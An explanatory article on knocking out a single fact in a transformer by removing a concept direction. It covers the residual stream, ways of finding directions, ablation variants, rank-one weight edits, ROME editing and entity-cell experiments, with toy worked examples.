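# Knocking out one fact in a transformer: removing a single concept direction and reading the damage

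## What a fact looks like inside a transformer, and what it means to remove a direction

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Given "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Interpretability researchers study what happens inside the network between the prompt and that answer. In one kind of experiment, called a knockout, a researcher picks a direction in the model's internal vectors that seems to stand for a concept, such as France, deletes it while the model runs, and looks at what the model then gets wrong.

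Deleting a concept direction takes one line of algebra. Researchers disagree about what the resulting damage means, and much of that disagreement stems from how a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, handles a fact.

### The residual stream

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The values that such vectors take during a run are called activations.

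Each layer makes two additions to the stream. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update like this, leaving out some normalisation:

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the stream at token i after layer ℓ, a is the contribution of attention and m is the contribution of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention takes a weighted mix of the streams at the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to the current one. It is the only part of the network that moves information between tokens. The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each neuron in the MLP responds to a particular pattern in the stream and adds its own vector, scaled by how strongly it fired.

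Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added only by adding the opposite. The stream halfway up the network is therefore a running total, and changing it there changes the input to every later layer.

After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary using the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one row per token. A token's score is the dot product of its row and the final vector at the last token of the prompt, computed by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The score is high when the row points in much the same direction as the final vector. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

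### How a model recalls a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object.

The usual account of how a transformer recalls a fact comes from Geva and colleagues. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model already completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". In their account, the residual stream at the subject's last token first accumulates attributes of the subject. Information about the relation then reaches the prompt's last token, where attention extracts the attribute that completes the prompt.

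In one experiment, researchers applied the unembedding to the intermediate residual stream at the subject's last token, as though it were the final layer's output, to see which attributes had gathered there. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top words included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top fifty tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing the MLP contributions across a run of early layers in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88 per cent, while zeroing the attention contributions cut it by less than 30 per cent, so the early MLPs evidently gather most of the attributes.

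Next, they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in a band of middle and upper layers, and the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. That effect came at earlier layers, which is why they think information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject. They call this method a knockout too, but it blocks attention between tokens rather than removing a direction. Then they read attention's contribution through the unembedding. On 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, the top word in at least one layer was already the final answer, compared with 31.3 per cent for the MLPs. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's stream at that point, so attention was selecting it over many higher-ranked words.

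On nearly a third of the prompts, attention never visibly extracted the answer. The two models are also old and small, and Geva and colleagues acknowledge that reading an intermediate residual stream as if it were the final one is only approximate, especially in early layers. The account is still adequate as a rough sketch. Whether the association is stored in one place is a separate dispute.

On this account, the residual stream at "France" comes to hold not only Paris but also other information about the country, such as its language, continent and other cities, so a knockout aimed at France affects all of it.

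### Deleting a direction

The working assumption is that a concept such as "France" corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern across all the numbers in the stream. No single number represents it. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. In the compact version given in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), every concept has its own vector, and the model's internal state h is the sum of the vectors of the concepts present.

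If that is right, a researcher can look for a concept direction: a unit vector u (a vector of length one) whose component in an activation tracks how strongly the concept is present. The component is the dot product h·u. There are several ways to find u, such as training a simple classifier on activations. The removal formula is the same whichever way the direction was found:

h' = h − (h·u)u

Removing a direction, given by a unit vector u, from an activation h means subtracting h's component along u, which gives h' = h − (h·u)u. The result has no component along u, since h'·u = h·u − (h·u)(u·u) and u·u is 1 for a unit vector. Everything at right angles to u stays the same, so an activation that had no component along u is unchanged.

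*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses the formula in this form on sequence models that track parities and bracket depth, which are not facts about the world. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses the same formula to delete a direction for a behaviour. A knockout, or rank-one ablation, applies the formula to a concept direction and then lets the model run as normal.

### A worked example with three axes

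Take an invented model whose final vector has only three numbers, for France, capital and western Europe. At the end of "the capital of France" its state is (3, 2, 1): strongly France, fairly strongly capital, somewhat western European. The vocabulary has four words, with these rows in the unembedding:

- Paris (1, 1, 0.8)
- Lyon (1, 0, 1)
- Rome (0, 1, 1)
- Tokyo (0, 1, 0)

The clean run processes the prompt without any intervention. Paris scores 3×1 + 2×1 + 1×0.8 = 5.8, Lyon 4, Rome 3 and Tokyo 2, so the model answers Paris.

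The state's component along the France axis, whose unit vector is (1, 0, 0), is 3. Removing it leaves (0, 2, 1). Paris's score drops to 2.8 while Rome's stays at 3, so the model answers Rome. Removing the capital axis instead leaves (3, 0, 1), where Lyon scores 4 and Paris scores 3.8.

A second prompt, "the capital of Italy", has the state (0, 2, 1), and its clean answer is Rome. This state has no France component, so the first removal doesn't change it. The second removal leaves (0, 0, 1), with Rome and Lyon tied at 1.

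| Prompt and intervention | State | Paris | Lyon | Rome | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France, clean run | (3, 2, 1) | 5.8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Capital of France, France removed | (0, 2, 1) | 2.8 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Capital of France, capital removed | (3, 0, 1) | 3.8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Capital of Italy, clean run | (0, 2, 1) | 2.8 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Capital of Italy, France removed | (0, 2, 1) | 2.8 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
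| Capital of Italy, capital removed | (0, 0, 1) | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Selective damage is the loss of the target fact while related and unrelated facts stay intact. Judged on these two prompts alone, removing the France axis does selective damage, because the model loses France's capital but keeps Italy's. Collateral damage is the loss of anything the knockout was not aimed at. Removing the capital axis causes collateral damage, because the model can no longer choose between Rome and Lyon when asked for Italy's capital.

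In both cases the model makes a substitution, giving a fluent wrong answer in place of the lost one rather than no answer or gibberish. A wrong answer is a near-miss if it has either the right type, as Rome does (a capital), or the right country, as Lyon does.

However, the knockout looks selective only if the researcher tests for collateral damage on Italy alone. A third prompt, with the state (3, 0, 1), asks for a French city other than the capital. Its clean answer is Lyon, but removing the France axis leaves the state (0, 0, 1), and Lyon ties with Rome. The knockout removed the concept of France, which other facts depend on besides the one about Paris. Removing only that fact would require a direction that represents "capital of France" and nothing else, and this toy model has none.

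After the France removal, Rome's score is 0.2 higher than Paris's. Softmax over the four scores shows that Paris has fallen from about 80 per cent to 35 per cent, while Rome is at 43 per cent. An experimenter who records only the top answer would wrongly conclude that the fact is gone.

### What the toy takes for granted

The example works cleanly because each concept has its own axis, at right angles to the others. Suppose the researcher's direction for France points partly towards western Europe: u = (0.8, 0, 0.6) instead of (1, 0, 0). The state for "the capital of France" then has a component of 3 along u, and removing it leaves (0.6, 2, −0.8). Paris scores 1.96, Rome 1.2 and Tokyo 2, so Tokyo now replaces Paris as the answer. Removal also lowers Rome's score on the Italian prompt from 3 to 2.64, though Rome still ranks first.

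A lean of that size is plausible. The cosine between the two versions of u is 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). When *From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted its direction for a behaviour twice, on separate halves of the data, the two results had a cosine of 0.82. In a real residual stream, much of the difference may have no effect on the answer, whereas in the toy all of it lies along a concept that does affect the answer. Still, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives right angles between concepts as the condition for changing one without changing the others, and notes that the angles are rarely exact in practice.

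Researchers disagree about whether the axes exist. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which several models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses.

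Lee and colleagues list country and capital among the relations for which researchers have found linear structure, and company and chief executive among those for which they have not, even though models learn both well. One proposed reason is that countries and their capitals appear together more often in training text. But those studies found a regular step from countries to their capitals, which does not by itself give France a direction of its own. Lee and colleagues also warn against confusing whether a feature can be read from an activation with whether the model uses it to produce its output. A knockout is meant to disrupt that use. In the toy model, any feature that can be read is also used, because each concept sits in exactly one place and there are no layers after the removal to work around the loss.

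Without those assumptions, the same experimental result can be read in three ways. One is that a fact can be controlled from a single place in the model. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing one neuron (not a direction) in Qwen2.5-7B can wipe out recall about one person or place and leave recall about others nearly intact. Jiang argues that removing one direction does not test causal necessity, the claim that the model cannot give the answer once the information in question is unavailable, because the information usually survives elsewhere in the same activation. A third reading is that a direction matters for some uses of a piece of information but not others. This is based on experiments that swap one concept for another. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replacing Spanish with French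 inside a model that has read a Spanish passage changes which famous author it names, but the model continues writing in Spanish.

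## How a single-direction knockout is carried out

The experiments behind these three readings differed in what they removed, at which layers, and how. Anyone knocking out a single fact faces the same choices, and each choice affects what the result can mean.

### Choosing the fact

A knockout can reveal damage only if the model could produce the correct answer beforehand. Yona and colleagues took their questions from PopQA, a question set based on Wikidata. Qwen2.5-7B's five most likely next tokens included the start of an accepted answer on only 109 of 262 questions, so they counted only those 109 when testing whether a neuron could restore recall.

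A model can also encode a fact and still spread its probability over other continuations. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), Guo, Li and Chen report that Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of only 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A small disturbance could stop an answer like that from being the top prediction, so a phrasing that gives the answer a higher probability makes a better test. Many experiments score only the first token of the answer, which can't distinguish "New York" from "New Delhi".

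Using several phrasings makes a researcher less likely to disrupt one wording and mistake that for removing the fact. The choice of phrasings also affects which direction the researcher finds, because the search picks up whatever the prompts have in common. Yona and colleagues used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", which share only the person. Paraphrases of "The capital of France is" share the subject, the relation and the answer, so a direction that is consistent across them could represent any of the three. It makes sense to find the direction with some phrasings and test it on others.

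### Finding the direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. A researcher runs the model on prompts with the concept and prompts without it, averages the activations of each group at one layer, and subtracts:

w = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

Dividing w by its length gives the unit vector u. The concept that w represents depends on which two groups of prompts are compared. Comparing "The capital of France is" with "The capital of Japan is" mixes the subject with the answer, because the country and its capital change together. To isolate the subject, the researcher can compare many different questions about France with the same questions about other countries. Comparing questions about capitals with questions about languages, across many countries, gives the relation. Comparing prompts that lead to "Paris", whatever the question, with prompts that lead to other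 cities gives the answer word.

*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a proof, credited to Belrose, that supports using the difference of means. If a model encodes a concept linearly but the researcher doesn't know which direction the model reads, the difference of means is the only direction certain to push the concept the right way. However, the proof is about adding a vector, not removing one.

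A linear probe learns weights w and a constant b so that sigmoid(h·w + b), a number between 0 and 1, is high when the concept is present in the activation h and low when it is absent. The weights give the direction that best separates the two groups, which may not be the direction that encodes the concept. Suppose one number in the activation holds the concept's strength plus some noise, s + n, and another holds only the noise, n. The best probe weights are (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the noise. Removing that direction turns (s + n, n) into (s/2 + n, s/2 + n), so half of the concept's strength stays in the first number and the other half moves to the second. Removing the difference of means, (1, 0), would leave (0, n), which deletes the concept completely.

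A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector, which measures how active the feature is, and a decoder vector, which the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction in proportion to that activity. The encoder vector has the same weakness as a probe, so Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the decoder vector as the feature's direction. Nobody chooses in advance what a feature stands for. Usually a language model labels it from texts that activate it, and the label may name a subject, a relation, a word or something vaguer.

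Even a well-labelled feature may be a poor target. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) warns, based on small toy models, that a feature's decoder vector can point in the right direction even if its encoder never responds to the concept. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas rather than facts, rejects single-feature removal because, if several features share a concept, removing one leaves the others in place and understates the concept's role.

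For an MLP neuron, the direction is its output vector, which it adds to the residual stream when it fires. Yona and colleagues first measured each neuron's normal activity on 399 generic prompts. They used this baseline to standardise the neuron's activations at the last token of an entity's name, then scored the neuron by dividing the squared mean of the standardised activations by their standard deviation. The top-ranked neuron therefore fires strongly and consistently across different prompts about the entity, so its output vector should represent that entity.

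Using the unembedding row for "Paris" as the direction to remove at a middle layer assumes that the model already represents the word there in the form it will have at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that readings based on this assumption favour some tokens, are unreliable in early layers, and fail altogether on the models BLOOM and OPT. Removing the same direction from the final vector instead sets the word's score to zero by construction, so the model stops answering "Paris" only because the experiment has blocked that word.

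The J-lens vector corrects for the change of form between layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another vector changes slightly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines an average Jacobian for each layer ℓ:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here t is the token where the small change happens, and t′ is the same token or any later one. The average is over these pairs in a thousand prompts. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J(ℓ) gives the J-lens vectors for that layer as rows, one for each token in the vocabulary. On average, a small push along the vector for "Paris" raises that token's score, either immediately or later in the text. If J(ℓ) were the identity matrix, each J-lens vector would be the token's unembedding row.

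A J-lens vector can stand for the subject ("France"), the relation ("capital") or the answer ("Paris"), depending on which token the researcher picks. But it can only stand for a single token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that if only the token "photo" shows up, it might belong to "photoperiodism" or to some other word.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested the vectors in 19 open models by adding them about halfway up the network. In 18 models, this made the chosen word the top candidate for 92 to 100 per cent of the words tested. In the other, Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52 per cent at that depth and 98.7 per cent at a later layer. These results show that adding a vector can make its word the top candidate, but they don't establish that the model depends on the vector.

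### Which methods work best

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the main comparison, *AxBench*. They had a language model write texts with and without each of 500 concepts, then tested the methods at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Detection is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Steering means adding the direction to the activations to bring the concept into the model's writing. A language model graded the results from 0 to 2 for the concept, fluency and relevance, and failing on any of them makes the overall score low.

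| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The first three methods are statistically tied on detection, but the probe steers much worse than the other two. Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples greatly improves detection but does not improve steering. A direction chosen for a knockout may therefore track a concept very accurately and still have little influence on what the model does.

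Later work has narrowed the gap for SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen matched SAE features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and got steering scores close to those of fine-tuning, though still below prompting. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divides the activations into regions and reaches a detection score of 0.937 at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. That is 0.026 above the best SAE result at that layer, but below the 0.946 that Wu and colleagues had already measured there for the difference of means. On steering, however, *From Directions to Regions* (2026) found that the centres of local regions beat both SAE features and the difference of means in most settings.

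*Position* (2025) observes that tests of this kind start from a concept someone has already specified, whereas SAEs are meant to discover concepts nobody has listed. This is a fair defence of SAEs, but it matters little for a knockout, because the researcher already knows which fact to target. For a known target, the difference of means is a sensible starting point because it detects concepts as well as any other method and takes very little compute. However, none of these comparisons tested removal or used single facts.

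Guo and colleagues tested removal by setting individual SAE features to zero. On the Turkish prompt, removing the feature that their statistical method ranked first barely changed the answer's probability. Removing the one ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, even though it changed the activation only a quarter as much. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, but those results agree with it. The gradient can be used to estimate a removal's effect with little compute, since one backward pass through the model shows how sensitive the answer is to each number in the activation. When removing a feature had any effect, this estimate got the sign of the effect right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for predictions from probes.

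One reason for the gap is that an intervention can push activations outside the range that ordinary prompts produce, where the model may behave differently. Another is that a probe that reads only the last token predicts no effect from removing a feature that is active only on earlier tokens.

The same pattern appears in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), which targeted whether a statement is true rather than a particular fact. Removing a probe direction at layer 20 flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1 per cent of statements. Removing the 16 SAE features closest to that direction flipped 6.8 per cent, while removing 16 features that were both close to it and influential by gradient flipped 12.1 per cent. Computing the gradient can therefore help when choosing a direction, but using the gradient alone could select a direction that changes the answer and has nothing to do with the concept.

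### Choosing what replaces the component

Once the researcher has u, all three common interventions fit one formula, in which c is the new value of the component:

h' = h − (h·u − c)u

Zero ablation sets c to 0, which gives the earlier knockout formula. Mean ablation sets c to the component's average over a set of reference prompts. Negative ablation sets c to the original component times a negative number.

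Suppose a prompt's component along the direction is 6 and the average is 5. Setting the component to zero changes it by 6, and setting it to the mean changes it by 1. Multiplying it by −3, one of the factors Yona and colleagues used on their neurons, takes it from 6 to −18, a change of 24.

Zeroing and mean-setting delete the same information. After either one, every prompt has the same component along u, so nothing later in the network can use that component to tell France from Japan. But zeroing also removes the average component of 5. If later layers need that offset to work normally, zeroing can do damage unrelated to France. Mean-setting avoids this, provided the reference prompts are mostly about other things, because an average over prompts about France would restore the France signal to every prompt.

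Negative ablation preserves the information. A prompt with a value of 6 along the direction goes to −18 and one with 5 goes to −15, so the difference between them is reversed and tripled. This stronger intervention is more likely to produce a visible effect, but the damage may come from the push in the opposite direction rather than from the concept's absence.

Researchers usually knock out an SAE feature or neuron by changing its own activity, which removes less than deleting its direction from the residual stream. If a feature contributes 4 along its decoder vector, other features that partly share its direction might contribute another 2. Switching the feature off leaves the 2, while removing the direction deletes all 6. A result from changing one neuron's activity therefore doesn't necessarily hold for removing its direction.

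### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Where to remove a direction depends on the target. If attention retrieves the answer from the subject's last token, as Geva and colleagues think, a direction for France is best removed at the token "France" in the early and middle layers. Removing it from the prompt's last token near the output may be too late, because the model may already have retrieved "Paris".

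Many researchers intervene on every token so they don't have to pick one. Yona and colleagues did this with their neurons and note that most of the effect comes from the tokens where the neuron would have fired anyway. J-lens vectors also limit the choice of layer, because their readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network and mainly reflect the next word in the last few layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore uses a band of layers in between. This band can be too wide. In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) found it easy to overshoot when swapping concepts in smaller models, which needed interventions on fewer layers.

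The layer where a probe is most accurate may be the wrong layer for removing a concept's direction. It was the wrong one in every pretrained model Jiang tested, though he tested bracket tracking, not facts. In Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where accuracy fell by 30 points. In Mamba-130M, removal at the probe's best layer, 23, lowered accuracy by less than one point, compared with 46 points at layer 19. The drops varied widely between training runs, but in each model the most damaging layer came before the probe's best layer.

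Sometimes no single layer is best. In one small model, the probe was perfect at several layers in a row, so which one counted as best was a matter of chance. Removing the direction at one of them reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 12 to 14 per cent, but removing it at the next did not reduce it at all. Jiang takes the earliest layer where the probe's accuracy is within half a point of the best. Trying every layer is safer still, as long as the researcher picks the layer on one set of prompts and reports the damage on another.

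Later layers may also restore much of a component that was removed only once. Suppose the component along u at "France" is 6 after layer 10, and the researcher sets it to zero. The stream still contains other information about France, such as its language and cities. An MLP at layer 12 may respond to that information and add 4 along u, or attention may copy the concept from a token that the researcher didn't edit.

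To prevent this, the researcher has to repeat the removal after every later layer and at every token that could supply the concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a similar clamp in some experiments, holding the relevant components at their clean-run values at every layer and token so a concept cannot return. Since each layer has its own J-lens vector for a given word, such a clamp uses a different direction at each layer.

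### Building the knockout into the weights

When u is the same at every layer, the researcher can get the same result by editing the model's weights once. Attention and the MLP both finish by multiplying some vector a by a matrix W and adding the product, Wa, to the residual stream. Removing u from that addition gives

Wa − u(u·Wa) = (I − uuᵀ)Wa

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and uuᵀ is the square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the ith number of u times the jth. Multiplying any vector by uuᵀ gives that vector's component along u, times u. Because matrix multiplication can be regrouped, projecting the output is the same as using a new matrix from the start:

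W' = (I − uuᵀ)W

The researcher makes this change to every matrix that writes to the stream, and applies the same projection to any constants the layers add and to the tokens' starting vectors. The stream then starts with no component along u, and no layer can add one. The edited model therefore computes exactly what the original would with that component removed from the stream at every layer and token.

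Multiplying out gives W' = W − u(uᵀW). Every column of the subtracted matrix is a multiple of u, so that matrix has rank one, hence the name rank-one ablation. In the three-axis toy model, where u = (1, 0, 0) represents France, the edit sets the top row of every W to zero.

The equivalence holds only for zeroing one fixed direction at every token and layer. A knockout limited to the token "France", or to layers 10 to 20, has no equivalent weight edit. Some models, including Gemma 2, rescale each number in a layer's output before adding it to the stream. This can bring back a component along u, so in these models the projection has to come after the rescaling. Researchers also use this operation widely on behavioural traits.

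### Checking that the intervention worked

The first check is that the researcher read and changed the same vector. Jiang shows that software can easily cause a mismatch. In Mamba, a network design that works without attention, each block returns its own output and the running total separately. The total doesn't yet include the output, so anyone who saves only the total is one block behind. That vector differed from the true stream by 31 per cent of its length in the middle of the network and by more than 90 per cent at either end. With GPT-NeoX models, a standard option for saving the stream at every layer returns the last entry after the final normalisation. A probe trained on that entry finds a direction in a different vector from the one the knockout edits, and the program gives no error. A simple test is to read the stream again after the intervention and confirm that its component along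 u is zero, or whatever value the researcher chose.

The second check is that activations vary more along u than along a random direction. Probes can fail this check because researchers often rescale every number in the activation to the same spread before training, then divide the probe's weights by the original spreads afterwards. Suppose two numbers have spreads of 10 and 0.1, and the trained probe gives each a weight of 1. Dividing by the spreads changes the weights to 0.1 and 10, so the direction lies almost entirely along the number that hardly varies. Removing that direction changes almost nothing, whether or not the model uses the concept.

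Jiang discards single-direction results when the direction has less than three times the variance of a random direction. Most of the directions in his experiments had tens of times that variance. The exception was a pretrained Mamba model on a task of tracking whether a count is odd or even. Its probe direction averaged 1.0 times the random level, so the 0.02 per cent drop after removal was no evidence that the model could do without the information. This check measures how much of the activation the knockout removes. Comparing the damage with the damage from control directions is a separate test. Removing a direction that passes both can still leave the information in the activations, as Jiang found when he trained a fresh probe on the edited activations.

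## The view that a fact has one place where it can be switched off

On the most optimistic reading of a knockout, a small part of the model controls each fact, so a researcher who finds that part can turn the fact off and leave everything else working. That part could control the fact without storing it. For example, a single neuron could be the model's only way to access what it knows about Barack Obama, even if that knowledge is stored elsewhere. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) provided some of the earliest evidence for local control in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, where they weakened a model's recall of facts by suppressing neurons. Later experiments restored or rewrote facts.

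### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for the place where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact by damaging a prompt and then repairing it one activation at a time. Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs. The first is a clean run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle", and the researchers save all the activations. In the second run they add random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle", so the model no longer knows what the prompt is about and gets the answer wrong. The third run keeps the noise but puts back one saved activation. The recovery of "Seattle" is that activation's indirect effect:

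indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring an MLP's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring the stream in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, since the model is about to give its answer there.

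Meng and colleagues then repeated the tracing with the MLPs at the subject's last token frozen in their noisy state. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers helped about as much as before. Freezing attention instead did not have this effect. They concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and output the properties the model has memorised about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

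Tracing finds activations that are enough to restore part of an answer when the rest of the subject is corrupted with noise. A knockout tests whether the model would fail without those activations on an ordinary prompt, which tracing doesn't do.

### Rank-one model editing

If a middle-layer MLP works like a lookup table, we should be able to change one entry. Meng and colleagues treat the MLP's second matrix, W, as the table. The key, k, is the list of neuron activations that the first half of the MLP produces, and the value is the output, Wk. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), has three steps.

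To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they first need the subject's key, k\*. They get it by averaging the neuron activities at the last token of "The Space Needle" over a sample of short random texts that end with the name. Next they search for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at that token. The search also penalises any change in what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, they change the matrix:

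Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C records how the numbers in the keys vary together across Wikipedia text. For any key k, the new output is the old one, Wk, plus Λ times the dot product of k and C⁻¹k\*. For the Space Needle's own key, that dot product cancels the denominator in Λ, so the output is exactly v\*. The output doesn't change for keys whose dot product with C⁻¹k\* is zero. The update includes C⁻¹ to limit interference with the other entries.

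Suppose keys have only two numbers and C is the identity matrix. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0), the Colosseum's is (0, 1), and W turns them into vectors for Seattle and Rome. Changing the Space Needle's location to Paris gives Λ = Paris − Seattle. The Space Needle's key now produces Paris, and the Colosseum's still produces Rome. A third subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) used to produce 0.6 of Seattle plus 0.8 of Rome, and now produces 0.6 of Paris plus 0.8 of Rome. The edit therefore also changes the output for other subjects whose keys resemble the target's.

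Like a ROME edit, a knockout built into the weights changes a matrix by a rank-one term, W' = W − u(uᵀW), but it removes the output along u for every key. If u is the direction for Seattle, the knockout removes the Seattle output for the Space Needle and every other subject that had it, without replacing it. ROME picks out one subject by its key and gives it a new answer. A successful ROME edit therefore shows that one subject's entry can be overwritten, but it is weak evidence of what removing a direction would do.

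After editing with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the target answer to 88.1 per cent of reworded questions in a standard set, up from 21.3 per cent before. Accuracy on unrelated facts did not fall, although Meng and colleagues warn that this check is not sensitive to damage. They also tested the edits on a harder set of false statements they wrote. They report that ROME's edits carried over to rewordings and stayed specific to the subject, while each rival method failed on one or the other.

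### Objections to tracing and editing

If tracing finds the layer that holds a fact, edits should work best at that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by editing facts at different layers of GPT-J and comparing each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. The two were essentially unrelated. The layer alone predicted success well, and adding the tracing result barely improved the prediction. Edits could succeed at layers where tracing had found little.

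Defenders can fairly answer part of this objection. Each layer adds to a running total, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributes. Meng and colleagues had themselves proposed that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. Tracing measures which activations carry a fact on a given prompt, while editing measures where a new vector can override it, so the best place for one need not be the best place for the other.

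Meng and colleagues offered the edit as a test of their hypothesis about where the fact is stored. But if edits also succeed where the fact is not stored, success at the traced layer can't confirm that the fact is stored there, which leaves only the tracing as evidence for its location.

Ma, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*, found that edited models recalled a new fact well in the direction of the edit but badly in reverse. ROME's formula explains this result because the key k\* comes from the words "The Space Needle". A prompt such as "The best-known landmark in Seattle is" doesn't contain those words, so it doesn't trigger the edited entry before the model answers, and the model can still name the Space Needle.

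Meng and colleagues accept that their edits work in one direction and that changing both directions takes two edits. In their view, the model stores "Space Needle, so Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark, so Space Needle" as separate entries. That is a reasonable defence of the lookup table, but it weakens the claim that a fact has one place. At best, only the route from a particular subject to a particular answer has one place.

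### Entity cells

Yona and colleagues avoid some of these problems by suppressing something the model already has, whereas ROME writes in something new. Their idea comes from the "grandmother cell" hypothesis in neuroscience, which holds that a single neuron may respond to one particular person. The equivalent in a language model is an entity cell, an MLP neuron that responds to one person, place or thing and writes a matching pattern into the residual stream.

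They searched seven models for such neurons, using 200 well-known entities and taking the top-ranked neuron for each. The search covered every layer, but in Qwen2.5-7B, 99 per cent of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. That fits the idea that the model identifies who or what a name refers to before it retrieves facts about it.

The neuron for Barack Obama is number 10,941 in layer 2, counting layers from zero. Yona and colleagues multiplied its activity by lower and lower numbers, from 1 (no change) down to −3, and measured how well the model still recalled facts about him. Their score compares the answer's log-probability with a baseline in which they replace his name with names the model has never seen. At −3, the score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, so the model did little better than with an unfamiliar name. The score for Donald Trump, the control, fell from 1.0 to 0.996.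 The model still completed the prompts fluently.

The Trump control is weaker than it looks. Negative ablation multiplies the neuron's activity, so a neuron that barely fires on "Donald Trump" hardly changes when multiplied by −3. The result therefore shows that the neuron fires selectively, but not that an equally large push would leave the model's output on "Donald Trump" unharmed. A stronger control would use an unrelated neuron to push the residual stream just as hard at "Barack Obama", to measure how much of the loss comes from the size of the push.

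Yona and colleagues call this a test of causal necessity, but that is too strong. They pushed the neuron's activation far in the opposite direction, and the model might still recall Obama if the neuron were only switched off.

They ran the same test on all 200 entities and called a cell trustworthy if suppressing it caused a substantial loss for its entity without destabilising the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, 131 cells passed: 26 of 48 for people, 56 of 82 for locations, 4 of 6 for organisations and 45 of 64 for the rest, mostly films and television series. The cells for some famous entities failed, including those for George W. Bush, Mark Twain, Italy, Berlin and New York. So did the cells for all 16 entities whose top-ranked neuron was in the first layer.

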